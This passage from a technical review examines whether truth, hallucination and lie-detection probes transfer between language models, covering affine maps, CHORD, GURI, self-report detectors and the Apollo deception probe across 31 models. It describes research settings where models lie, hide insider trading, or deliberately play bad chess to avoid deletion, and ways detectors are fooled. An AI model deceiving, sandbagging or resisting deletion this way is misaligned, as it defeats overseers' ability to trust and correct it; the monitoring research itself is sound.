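The new probe is $N^{\top} w$, and $w \cdot c$ shifts every score by the same amount. A steering vector $\delta$, which researchers add to A's activations to change its behaviour, should instead become $M\delta$ for B.

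The two rules agree for a pure rotation but generally differ for other maps. In the stretched example, the probe $(1, 1)$ gives the original state a score of 1.4. The correct rule turns the probe into $(0.1, 1)$, which gives the stretched state $(8, 0.6)$ the same score. The steering rule would turn the probe into $(10, 1)$, which gives the stretched state a score of 80.6 and responds almost entirely to the first entry.

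Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes from Llama or Qwen into Gemma. The probes kept 86% to 91% of their advantage over guessing when moved with the correct rule, but at most 17% with the steering rule, and one fell slightly below chance. A researcher who used the steering rule could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that truth directions don't transfer between models.

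Model stitching tests a map between two networks by using it to transform an activation from one, then inserting the result into the other, which finishes the computation. If the combined network still performs well, the map has preserved the information the later layers use. According to Sadeghi and Becker, Chen and colleagues used affine stitches in 2025 to move probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes in the same family. Teams led by Bello and Oozeer moved steering vectors across sizes and families in the same year. Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, so their results can't show which of the two transfers more easily.

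All of these methods also have to decide which layers to pair. The usual choice is equal relative depth, so that layer 8 of 32 corresponds to layer 12 of 48. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a small network learn the pairing. It takes the activations $X$ from all layers of the first model at the last token of a prompt and predicts those of the second:

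$$Z = \alpha X W, \qquad \hat{X} = Z + \text{FF}(Z)$$

The weights in each row of $\alpha$ add up to 1 and mix the first model's layers to approximate one layer of the second. The matrix $W$ converts the features, and FF is a small neural network that makes further corrections. The weights in $\alpha$ vary with the prompt.

Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for 42 ordered pairs among seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Layers corresponded roughly by depth, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers in the other model. Using only the single best layer made results worse, and the learned pairing helped most between models from different families. A probe that fails to transfer at one fixed pair of layers might therefore succeed with a mixture of layers.

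### How well aligned probes work

Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with truthfulness is close to a direct test of the correspondence claim. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers. On new questions, each probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.97 in its own model. They then fitted affine maps on 12,800 unlabelled pieces of text from Wikipedia, moved every probe to both of the other models, and calculated how much of the receiving model's own result the moved probe achieved:

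$$\rho = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{moved}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - 0.5}$$

A value of 1 means the transferred probe is as good as one trained on the receiving model, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The six transfers gave values from 0.81 to 0.91, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.87 to 0.92.

A repeat of the test used a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations and change their number of dimensions. It kept 80% to 93%, about as much as the full affine map. The argument from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis implied that a rotation estimated from unlabelled sentences would be enough, and this was nearly true for these three models.

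The maps explained only 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new Wikipedia text, and only 13% to 26% on the TruthfulQA answers. The probes must have relied on a part of the activations that the maps happened to preserve. So a truth probe can transfer between models that aren't alike in most respects, and a low overall similarity score doesn't rule this out.

An AUROC near 1 understates the losses, because two groups of scores that barely overlap can move closer together with little effect on their ranking. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also estimated the distance between true and false answers in standard deviations. The probes for truthfulness and for sentiment, the study's other main concept, kept 65% to 79% of their separation. The study didn't test thresholds. An error in the map could put a threshold in the wrong place, so an operator might still need labelled examples from the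 new model.

The design of the probe also affects whether it transfers. Sadeghi and Becker's best probes adjust for how much activations vary within the true and false groups. The difference between the class means, which Marks and Tegmark had found better for changing LLaMA-2's output, doesn't adjust for this. When trained on Gemma, that probe barely separated true from false in Gemma itself, with an AUROC of 0.60, and reached only 0.52 to 0.58 on the other models, so someone who tried only that probe would have found almost no transfer from Gemma.

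These results do not show that a lie detector can move between models. All three models processed the same answers, labeled by whether they were factually correct, so the probes detect whether a piece of text is true, not whether a model believes its own words. The probes were also trained on TruthfulQA and tested only on new TruthfulQA questions. Liu and colleagues' TruthfulQA probe did little better than guessing on other datasets, even within its own model, and a perfect map between models would transfer that weakness along with the probe. The six transfers involve only three models, all transformers, so they are not six independent confirmations.

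Predicting a model's own mistakes is harder. Sudakov and colleagues trained probes to detect hallucinations on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, then mapped activations between models so that each probe could be applied to a model it wasn't trained on. AUROC averaged 0.683 between models of similar size, 0.693 when a larger model's probe was applied to a smaller model, and 0.658 when a smaller model's probe was applied to a larger one. A developer reusing an old probe on a larger new model would face the last case, which had the lowest score.

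The learned pairing of layers gave little advantage there. It scored only 0.004 higher than pairing layers by relative depth (0.654), a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain was about 0.04 for similar-sized models and about 0.03 for a larger model's probe. The comparison covers only ways of mapping activations and doesn't include a probe trained directly on the model under test, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by transferring the probe.

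These scores are modest even though the maps look good by other measures. In about 96% of cases, the mapped activation was the nearest one to the second model's real activation for the same prompt. That is enough to identify the prompt, but a hallucination probe has to distinguish right from wrong answers to similar questions. Some of the transferred probe's success may come from questions that are hard for every model. Usama and Chang's correctness probe for reasoning problems did even worse after transfer, barely beating a strategy of always guessing the more common outcome.

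In one experiment, Sadeghi and Becker did get good transfer with labels that depend on each model's own answers. They asked the three models 4,000 factual questions, took six answers to each, and trained probes to predict from the end of the question whether all six would fail. Probes moved to another model kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC. But refusals to answer made up 68% to 92% of the failures. The probes may mostly have detected that a model was about to say "I don't know", which is probably easier to detect than a confident mistake.

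Steering vectors transferred less well than probes. The mean-difference vector for truthfulness, moved with the correct rule, had 44% to 69% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector on its preference for true answers. For sentiment, the range was 65% to 93%. Sadeghi and Becker note that the imperfect maps may explain some of the loss. They also found that, even within one model, the best direction for detecting truth was not the best for steering, so a failed attempt to steer is weak evidence against a probe.

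### Moving a detector of lies

All of these probes concern true text or mistaken answers. In *Rift*, Petr Nyoma trained probes on instructed lies and used relative representations to transfer them between model families. The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters in Qwen2.5, 1.7 billion in SmolLM2 and 3.8 billion in Phi-3-mini. Each gave honest and false answers about 24 facts from geography, science and history. Nyoma used 48 neutral prompts as anchors, computed cosine similarities to them at a layer 65% of the way through each model, and standardized the resulting codes separately for each model.

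Probes trained on one model family and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.933, with all six pairs between 0.87 and 0.98. These scores may not show that lie detection transfers, because the lies all came from the same role-play instructions, while the honest prompts were short direct questions. Kumar showed with Gemma that a probe can score almost perfectly by detecting the instruction instead of the lie.

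Nyoma therefore added a different kind of lie, from a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Mean AUROC was 0.873 when only the format changed and 0.821 when the family changed too, so more than half of the drop from 0.933 appears even within a family. The paper gives the number of statistically significant transfers between formats as 16 of 18 in the results but 17 of 18 in the discussion of caveats.

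The change of format rules out a probe that depends on one template's exact wording. The probe could still be detecting the instruction to mislead someone, which both formats include, and that signal might well transfer between model families too.

Prompt length was a more serious problem. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with repeated filler until they were as long as the lying ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed, and the AUROC for Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0.

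Adding a few meaningless words to the start of a prompt reversed the probe, which still separated lies from honest answers but ranked nearly all of them the wrong way round. This filler seems to have affected Phi-3 unusually strongly, raising the distance between the codes for honest answers and lies to 0.35, compared with about 0.10 in the other models. Nyoma leaves open whether the probe's original success depended on length or the filler itself caused the failure.

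A fairer test would put honest and false answers after the same prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did within single models, and then use an affine map to transfer the probe to another model. Sadeghi and Becker's success with true and false text makes this worth trying. Nyoma's probes haven't been tested this way, so their high scores are poor evidence that models represent lying itself in similar ways.

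### Detectors that need no map

Instead of translating activations, one could look for a quantity that means the same thing in every model. Nyoma's other proposal in *Rift* is of this kind. It starts from a matrix that holds a text's activations at one layer, with a row for each token. The singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ of this matrix measure how much of it lies along its main direction, the next most important direction, and so on. The residual rank is the share left over after the first $k$:

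$$\text{residual rank} = \frac{\sigma_{k+1} + \sigma_{k+2} + \cdots}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \cdots}$$

Nyoma set $k$ to 8. For example, with $k = 2$ and singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first two make up 8 of the total of 10, leaving a residual rank of 0.2. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would be 0.3 because the activations spread over more directions. Nyoma hypothesizes that a model that lies has to handle both the truth and the false answer, which adds structure. Rotating the activations doesn't change the singular values, so it doesn't affect the residual rank, though it makes an ordinary probe fail.

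An instructed lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question in every case tested, which covered 18 questions on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 40 on Qwen2.5 7B and 34 on Phi-3-mini. To separate lying from being wrong, Nyoma also fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2. One learned to give correct answers normally and wrong answers when the question contained a trigger, while the other learned only the wrong answers. The residual rank was 0.165 for the triggered lies and 0.077 for the same wrong answers from the other copy.

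The trigger confounds this comparison because it adds text to the prompt. Without it, the first copy's honest answers scored 0.076, almost the same as the other copy's wrong answers, which also had no trigger. The extra text could therefore account for the whole difference. Length does affect the measure. A text of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight nonzero singular values, so its residual rank is exactly 0 regardless of what the model does.

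Nyoma tested whether prompt length explained the result by padding honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:", and lies still scored higher on all 20 questions. But repeated words probably add little variety to the activations, so this is a weak control. The bluffing game is better evidence because the model made up its own lies and the truthful comparison had a prompt of similar length. The measure again separated lies from truthful responses perfectly, but the two prompts still contained different instructions.

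Even if residual rank tracks lying, it doesn't provide a threshold that works across models. Lies by Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average residual rank of 0.227, the same as honest mistakes by Qwen2.5 7B. The method works best when someone already has two answers to the same question and knows that exactly one is a lie, but a monitor rarely has that information.

Deng and colleagues trained one detector on several models at once. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5. In each test, they trained the detector on two families and tried to detect hallucinations in the third. The seven benchmarks covered factual questions, conversation, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools.

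They began with simple distances. For two tokens $t$ and $s$ at the same layer, they defined

$$r(t, s) = e^{-|t - s|/\tau}\,\lVert h_t - h_s \rVert$$

The first factor shrinks as two tokens get further apart in the text, at a rate set by $\tau$, and the second is the distance between their activations. They used these numbers as weights to average the activations, then trained a small network on the result. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for raw activations. Adding relations between layers and between different parts of each vector raised it to between 0.69 and 0.73.

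The full detector, CHORD, learns which relations matter. It first spreads each model's vector evenly over a longer vector of standard length and fills the gaps with zeros. For example, three entries spread over six positions would occupy the first, third and fifth. CHORD then cuts the longer vector into equal blocks. Each combination of layer, token and block becomes a node in a graph, and every pair of nodes has an edge. The edge records the two nodes' distance in layer, token and block, and the similarity of their contents. An attention network passes information along the edges and combines all the nodes into a probability that the answer is truthful.

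The detector's training imitates the final test, in which it is applied to a model it wasn't trained on. Each step sets aside one of the training models, tries out updates on the others, and favours updates that also improve detection on the model set aside. This makes the detector less likely to learn patterns that occur in only one model.

The table gives the average AUROC over all eight models and seven benchmarks.

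| Method | AUROC on unseen families |
|---|---|
| Four ordinary detectors trained on activations | 0.50 to 0.52 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.715 |
| CHORD without its attention over relations | 0.708 |
| CHORD without the held-out-model training | 0.727 |
| CHORD | 0.804 |

InterrogateLLM needs no training. It reconstructs the question from the answer and checks whether the reconstructions match the original. It scored from 0.71 to 0.74, depending on the model. CHORD scored from 0.79 to 0.83 and came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Removing either its attention or its special training lowered its scores to about InterrogateLLM's level, so it seems to need both.

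The comparison with ordinary probes is less informative, because Deng and colleagues padded the vectors to equal length but did not fit a map between models. By the rotation argument, such probes should score about 0.5 whether or not the models share a truth direction. When Deng and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the benchmark instead, the ordinary detectors scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A probe with one of Sadeghi and Becker's maps would be a fairer comparison, since fitting the map needs only unlabelled text, which takes little compute to run through a new model. CHORD still has the advantage of working on a new model without a fitted map.

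It isn't obvious why CHORD works. Rotating two whole vectors together preserves their cosine and the distance between them, since $\lVert Rh_t - Rh_s \rVert = \lVert h_t - h_s \rVert$. But CHORD cuts the vectors into blocks, and a rotation mixes the blocks, which can change the distances between them. In the two-dimensional example, the state $(0.8, 0.6)$ has blocks 0.8 and 0.6, which differ by 0.2. After the 90-degree rotation, the blocks are −0.6 and 0.8, which differ by 1.4. The detector also takes the contents of each block as input, and those depend on the model's coordinates. Even the simpler version averages raw activations, so a rotation leaves only its weights unchanged. Deng and colleagues note that the order of the nodes doesn't affect their pooling step, but a rotation still changes the numbers inside each node.

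One possible explanation is that CHORD relies on general statistics, such as how large the activations are and how quickly they change from token to token. In blocks of several hundred entries, these statistics might stay similar after most rotations. Another is that the coordinates of real models may have more in common than the argument assumes. Researchers could test which is right by applying a random rotation to the held-out model's activations and running CHORD again. If the score fell to 0.5, the detector would depend on an accidental similarity that the next model family might not have.

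CHORD's labels measure truthfulness, not honesty. They also count "I don't know" answers as truthful, so a detector can gain some accuracy just by recognizing refusals. Deng and colleagues tested new models and new benchmarks separately but never together, and a monitor in use would probably encounter both at once.

Output probabilities don't depend on a model's internal coordinates, so a rotation that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged doesn't affect them. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces GURI, a detector that uses the ten most probable tokens at each step of an answer. Earlier detectors of this type used only the probabilities, so they could not distinguish a model split between "big" and "small" from one split between "big" and "huge", although only the first split reflects uncertainty about the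 facts.

Models split text into tokens differently, so GURI splits every candidate again with one shared tokenizer. It gives each piece a fixed random vector and averages the vectors for each candidate. A small network combines this average with the candidate's probability, and a transformer processes the sequence for the whole answer. The random vectors contain no information about meaning, but in the main design they worked at least as well as vectors from a trained language model. Unlike a probe, GURI also works on some closed models, whose activations outsiders can't see. On GPT-4.1, its average AUROC over three question-answering datasets was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for LOS-Net, a detector that uses only probabilities.

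Goldshtein and colleagues trained GURI on one of three open models (Gemma, Llama and Ministral) and applied it to the other two without further training. When the dataset stayed the same, GURI beat LOS-Net in 17 of 18 transfers and averaged 0.69. The exception was the transfer from Ministral to Llama on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, where GURI scored 0.497, compared with 0.689 in the reverse direction. The researchers ruled out missing token codes as the cause but found no explanation.

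GURI performed worse when the dataset changed along with the model. Its mean AUROC for transfer between HotpotQA and TriviaQA was 0.62, the same as that of a simple score based on the new model's token probabilities. When only one of the two datasets supplied a passage to answer from, GURI's AUROC fell to 0.51, while the simple score's was 0.59.

Goldshtein and colleagues' results are hard to compare with CHORD's because the two studies label refusals in opposite ways. Their study labels an answer factual if it contains the reference answer and a hallucination otherwise, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination. They also made the open models continue to 100 tokens even after an answer had ended, and a correct phrase anywhere in the extra text made the answer count as factual.

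GURI can detect uncertainty in any model that reports its candidate tokens and their probabilities, but a model may lie without being uncertain. A model firmly instructed to name Sydney as the capital of Australia could give "Sydney" nearly all the probability, just as an honest model would give "Canberra" nearly all of it.

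## Whether one model can detect another's errors from its text

GURI needs token probabilities from the model that wrote the reply, but a second model needs only the text. Researchers run model A's reply through model B and judge the reply from B's activations or answers. A probe on B is trained and used on the same model's activations, which avoids the coordinate mismatch that left ordinary probes near chance in Deng and colleagues' tests.

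When such a detector works, the text and B's knowledge are together enough to find the error. This doesn't show that A knew it was wrong, or that A and B share an internal state, since nobody has examined A's.

A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so rerunning model A on exactly the same prompt and reply reproduces the activations it had while writing the reply. Running model B on the same text, or running A with part of the prompt missing, produces different activations. Comparing how well A and B detect errors in A's text therefore gives a rough idea of how much A's own activations help.

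### Fabricated names, dates and citations

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with five transformers from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote long, detailed answers to factual requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities (names, dates, citations and so on) and labelled each as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The study counted both of the last two labels as hallucinations, so it could count an obscure but true detail as a hallucination.

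The probe sits 95% of the way through the reader's layers and scores every token. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the weights of the earlier layers, for the comparison between models, so these detectors change the reader's computation as well as measure it. They reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 on each model's own long answers, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for plain linear probes.

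A detector trained on one model's text usually had an AUROC on other models' text within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model score. A detector built on Mistral Small 24B also did about as well when trained on text by Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own text, with differences of at most 0.02. Developers could therefore reuse labelled text, which is expensive to produce, when they build a detector on a new model.

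The labels contain many errors. A human annotator checked only 50 and agreed with 84% of those, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in rephrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 729 (81%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. Errors of this size make it hard to interpret a gap of 0.02. The detectors could also have learned patterns specific to Claude's labelling, which would carry over perfectly from one model's text to another's because Claude labelled all of it.

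### Shared knowledge and shared mistakes

Obeso and colleagues conclude that their probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality". This is a fair description with respect to the models that wrote the text, because it made little difference which model wrote it. But each of the five models that read the text had its own probe, and nobody tested a probe on another model's activations. The probes may therefore rely on quite different internal features in each model to detect the same errors.

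Larger readers did better on every author's text, and every reader did better on text by smaller authors, which suggests that the reader's knowledge matters. Obeso and colleagues suggest that large models state true facts that a small reader doesn't know and so can't confirm. But the larger readers also had more adapter weights, which may account for part of their advantage.

Another possibility is that models tend to fail on the same things. If a reader has never encountered a minor court case, the author probably hasn't either, so the reader's unfamiliarity with the case predicts that the author made up its details. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 20, so they agree on 80. A probe that perfectly predicts B's success, and contains no information about A, will predict A's success with an AUROC of 0.76:

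$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{60}{70} + \frac{20}{30}\right) \approx 0.76$$

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this explanation on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question, before any answer. On mathematics, probes on another model's activations did as well as probes on the model's own. On factual questions, the same was true for two of the three models. Pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

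Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but still had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which would make sense if it came from the model's attempt to recall the fact. But the advantage was small, averaging at most 0.034 AUROC across layers when they added a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to the comparison.

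Even that may overstate what a monitor would lose by using an outside reader. On these questions, A always fails when B succeeds, so any signal of B's success pushes the probe toward the wrong answer. In the example above, the probe that scored 0.76 overall would score 0 on the 20 disagreements. The result is still good evidence that models have some private information about whether they can recall a fact, since otherwise neither set of activations should have an advantage.

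A model can judge another model's answers more accurately than the model that wrote them can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to judge answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself (it scored 83.5% on the exam, and Llama scored 78.3%).

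When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. The researchers take the similar accuracies as evidence that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. But always predicting that Llama would succeed would have been right about 78% of the time, so these accuracies don't clearly show that either model had learned anything. Ashuach and colleagues' test is more informative because it uses AUROC, which doesn't reward a constant guess.

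### Checking a text against its source

The reader needs less stored knowledge if the prompt includes the relevant facts. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) gave readers a document followed by a sentence that either agreed with it or didn't. A linear probe classified the sentence from the reader's activation at the sentence's final full stop. The readers included three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the much smaller GPT-2.

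They report F1, which combines the share of false sentences caught (recall) with the share of flagged sentences that really are false (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On news summaries, the best probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, and GPT-2 reached 0.78. Scores were lower on ContraTales, a set of stories whose last sentence may contradict an earlier one, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.70 in one experiment and 0.75 in another, while Gemma 2 27B scored 0.84. If half the endings are contradictory, as the paired design suggests, a detector that ignored the text and flagged every ending would score 0.67, only slightly worse than Gemma 2 9B.

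The news scores may also partly reflect how the examples were made, because GPT-4.1-mini wrote the false sentences on request, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may contain patterns that natural errors lack. It is also unclear whether the probe's direction represents truth. When they ran the probe on ordinary text, the passages with the lowest scores were consistently repetitive. Pushing Gemma 2 2B along the direction while it summarized articles raised its hallucination rate to 86%. Pushing it the other way gave a rate of 35%, but 84% of the summaries then repeated text. The direction may partly measure whether a sentence adds something new, which is useful for checking a summary but is a poor test of factual accuracy in general.

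In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used more natural errors from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked unsupported passages in responses that six models had written from supplied documents. They trained probes on 15,090 responses, using four reader models from the Qwen and Llama families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. AUROC on new responses was between 0.879 and 0.894, and it fell by only about 0.02 when one writing model's responses were left out of training.

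The size of the reader made little difference here. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, likewise found a spread of only 2.3 percentage points among seven readers, although the largest was 18 times the size of the smallest. Small readers seem to be good enough for comparing a text with its source, but a larger one helps when checking names and dates from memory.

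Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each reader directly whether a response contained anything unsupported. Each reader's answers had an AUROC between 0.418 and 0.728, far below that of a probe on the same model. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information missing from the answers. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and the readers were given none, so the comparison isn't quite fair. LettuceDetect, a text classifier that Kovács and Recski had earlier fine-tuned on the same annotations, scored 0.864. Much of the probes' advantage over the direct question may therefore come from training rather than from access to activations.

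A second model may also help locate errors in another model's text. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained classifiers to find the first token of each hallucination. Classifiers using the activations of a model that only read the text could match or beat those using the activations of the model that wrote it, even when the reader was the smaller model. But this is hard to measure because hallucinations are rare. In the test data for Mistral 7B, only 57 of 11,914 tokens were the first token of a hallucination.

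### Asking a model whether it lied

We would most expect a model to have an advantage over an outside reader in detecting its own lies, because a lie involves hidden knowledge and an honest error does not. Hopkins and colleagues tried to use this advantage by training models to report their own lies. They created 12 settings in which models contradict what they say under neutral questioning. In one, a model learns that it will be deleted if its chess rating gets too high, and then picks a bad move.

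Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models, mainly Gemma 3, to answer yes or no when given a transcript and a question such as "Did you lie?". They trained on half the types of lie and tested on all of them. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the models achieved without fine-tuning. Trials with larger models such as Qwen3-235B were inconclusive, partly because those models already reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

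The detectors worked best on lies that resembled those in their training data. For example, training on one kind of claimed inability helped them detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Adding more types of lie to the training data made no difference to how well they detected unseen types, whereas in Liu and colleagues' work on truthfulness, variety in the training data helped most.

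Hopkins and colleagues also compared ways of questioning models without fine-tuning them. Models of every size did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript was lying than when asked whether they themselves had lied. We would expect the opposite if a model had privileged access to its own lies and reported what it found. The model may have no information about why it gave its reply, as with the starred answers described earlier. Or it may have the information but stay in character and keep up the lie, which Hopkins and colleagues also consider. Only the first explanation would mean a probe has nothing to find.

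The wording of the prompts is a third explanation. The basic self-report prompt required a single letter, while the third-person prompt let the model reason first and then give a score from 1 to 100. Scores on a fine scale can rank examples better than a choice between two letters, and reasoning first may improve the judgment. A cleaner test would change only "you" to "the AI" in the prompt.

The labels also favour outside readers because they came from one, GPT-5, which was instructed to judge the content of a reply without inferring intent. Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it agreed best with a human annotator, one of the authors, but they checked only about ten examples of each type. Agreement was 100% for sycophancy, 70% for misleading explanations of the model's reasoning and 60% for games. Because the labels are this uncertain, some of the failure to generalize may reflect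 disagreement about what counts as a lie.

In the chess setting, the basic third-person prompt left out system messages, so the model reading the transcript was shown a bad move but not the threat of deletion. Including the threat would have revealed only that the playing model had a motive to play badly. A model that found the winning move and rejected it could produce the same transcript as one that never found it. A detector would then need the playing model's activations, or an honest record of its reasoning, to tell the two apart.

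## Whether the same training method works on every model

If detecting a deliberate lie requires the activations of the model that told it, researchers could train a new probe for each model using the same method, and that method would be the common test. To be useful, it has to work on models of different sizes and architectures. It also has to detect lies that models tell without being asked to, although most probes are trained on lies that researchers requested.

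### The Apollo probe and its correction

The best-known training method is the one used for the Apollo probe, named after the organisation Apollo Research. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the probe for Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. The model processes a short factual statement, cut off five words before its end, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to deceive. A logistic regression is trained on one layer's activations at the last five tokens to predict which instruction the model received.

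The probe scores a new answer by averaging its output over all the answer's tokens. The threshold is set so that the probe flags 1% of replies in ordinary chat unrelated to deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a version of their probe on role-play. They tested their probes on cases where Llama concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. They still thought this too weak for a robust defence.

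Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that sets this threshold. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens from all the ordinary replies and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. It should have averaged the scores within each reply first, because the probe scores a new answer by averaging its tokens' scores. Correcting the error cut the share of lies caught on the role-play data from 96% to 73.2%.

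For example, suppose 195 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, with every token scoring 0.1, and five short replies have two tokens each, with every token scoring 0.8. Only ten of the 19,510 tokens score 0.8, so the 99th percentile of the tokens is 0.1. A threshold just above 0.1 flags the five short replies, which is 2.5% of all replies instead of 1%. To flag no more than 1% of replies, the threshold has to be above 0.8, which would miss a lie that averages 0.5.

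The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, but it means the probe caught 96% of lies at a false positive rate above the stated 1%.

### Four detectors on 31 models

A result on Llama 3.3 70B can't show whether the training method works on other models, so Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on 31 open models. For each model, they refitted every detector that needs training, including the Apollo probe.

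Another was the Did-You-Lie probe, which the researchers designed themselves. After the model answers, they ask it "Did you lie in the last message?" and require a yes or no. The probe reads one layer's activations at that yes or no. As von Klinski and colleagues summarize it, the hope is that a lie becomes more salient in the activations when the model has to evaluate what it just did.

For training data, the researchers ask the model which country a famous city is in, then ask whether it lied. Different system prompts tell the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then insist that it told the truth. An honest model and an insistent liar both answer "no", so the probe can't tell them apart by detecting that word alone. A "yes" always follows a lie, because the researchers discard cases where an honest model falsely confesses. Asking instead whether the answer was honest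 or truthful lowered median balanced accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.79.

The unrelated-questions detector is the log-probability version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' method, with 50 questions. Replacing the log-probabilities with activations lowered its median score from 0.81 to 0.76.

The last detector is the judge described earlier, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation and the model's chain of thought, but not the system prompt, which might contain an instruction to lie. It rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model lied, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

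The test set is Varied Deception, described earlier, which has about 5,000 examples of trivia questions with honest and lying prompts. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to keep up the lie if challenged, which makes the task harder for detectors that ask a follow-up question.

Balanced accuracy rose with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The rank correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors.

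| Model | Apollo | Did-You-Lie | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

Both probes did better than chance on every model tested, so the methods also work on models other than Llama. The set included several mixture-of-experts models but no looped or diffusion models. The best method varied by model. The Apollo probe scored 0.27 higher than the Did-You-Lie probe on Gemma 4 31B but 0.06 lower on Qwen3.5 122B. Changing the Apollo probe's training data to the more varied instructions of Natarajan and colleagues raised its score on Qwen3.6 27B from 0.84 to 0.92 but lowered it on Qwen3.5 27B from 0.95 to 0.82. Those two models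 are closely related, so it would be hard to guess which training data to use for a new model.

Detection improves with model capability, but unevenly. The Apollo probe did no better on Kimi K2.6, which had the highest capability score, than on Llama 3.3 70B, which had one of the lowest. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, all of which answer without writing out their reasoning. Some of the judge's improvement therefore comes from having more text to read from newer models.

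The rise may also not mean that lies are easier to detect in more capable models. In Varied Deception, every lie follows a prompt to lie and every honest answer follows a prompt to be honest. A probe can do well on such data by detecting the prompt, as Kumar's did, so the rise may only show that more capable models represent their instructions more clearly.

Cooney and colleagues mention one test on a closed model, a 2025 study published by Anthropic in which Apollo-type probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. That result raised the possibility that probes fail on more capable models in general. The results from the 31 open models make this less likely for prompted lies, so the cause may be particular to Haiku or to the lies in the 2025 study.

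### Models trained to lie

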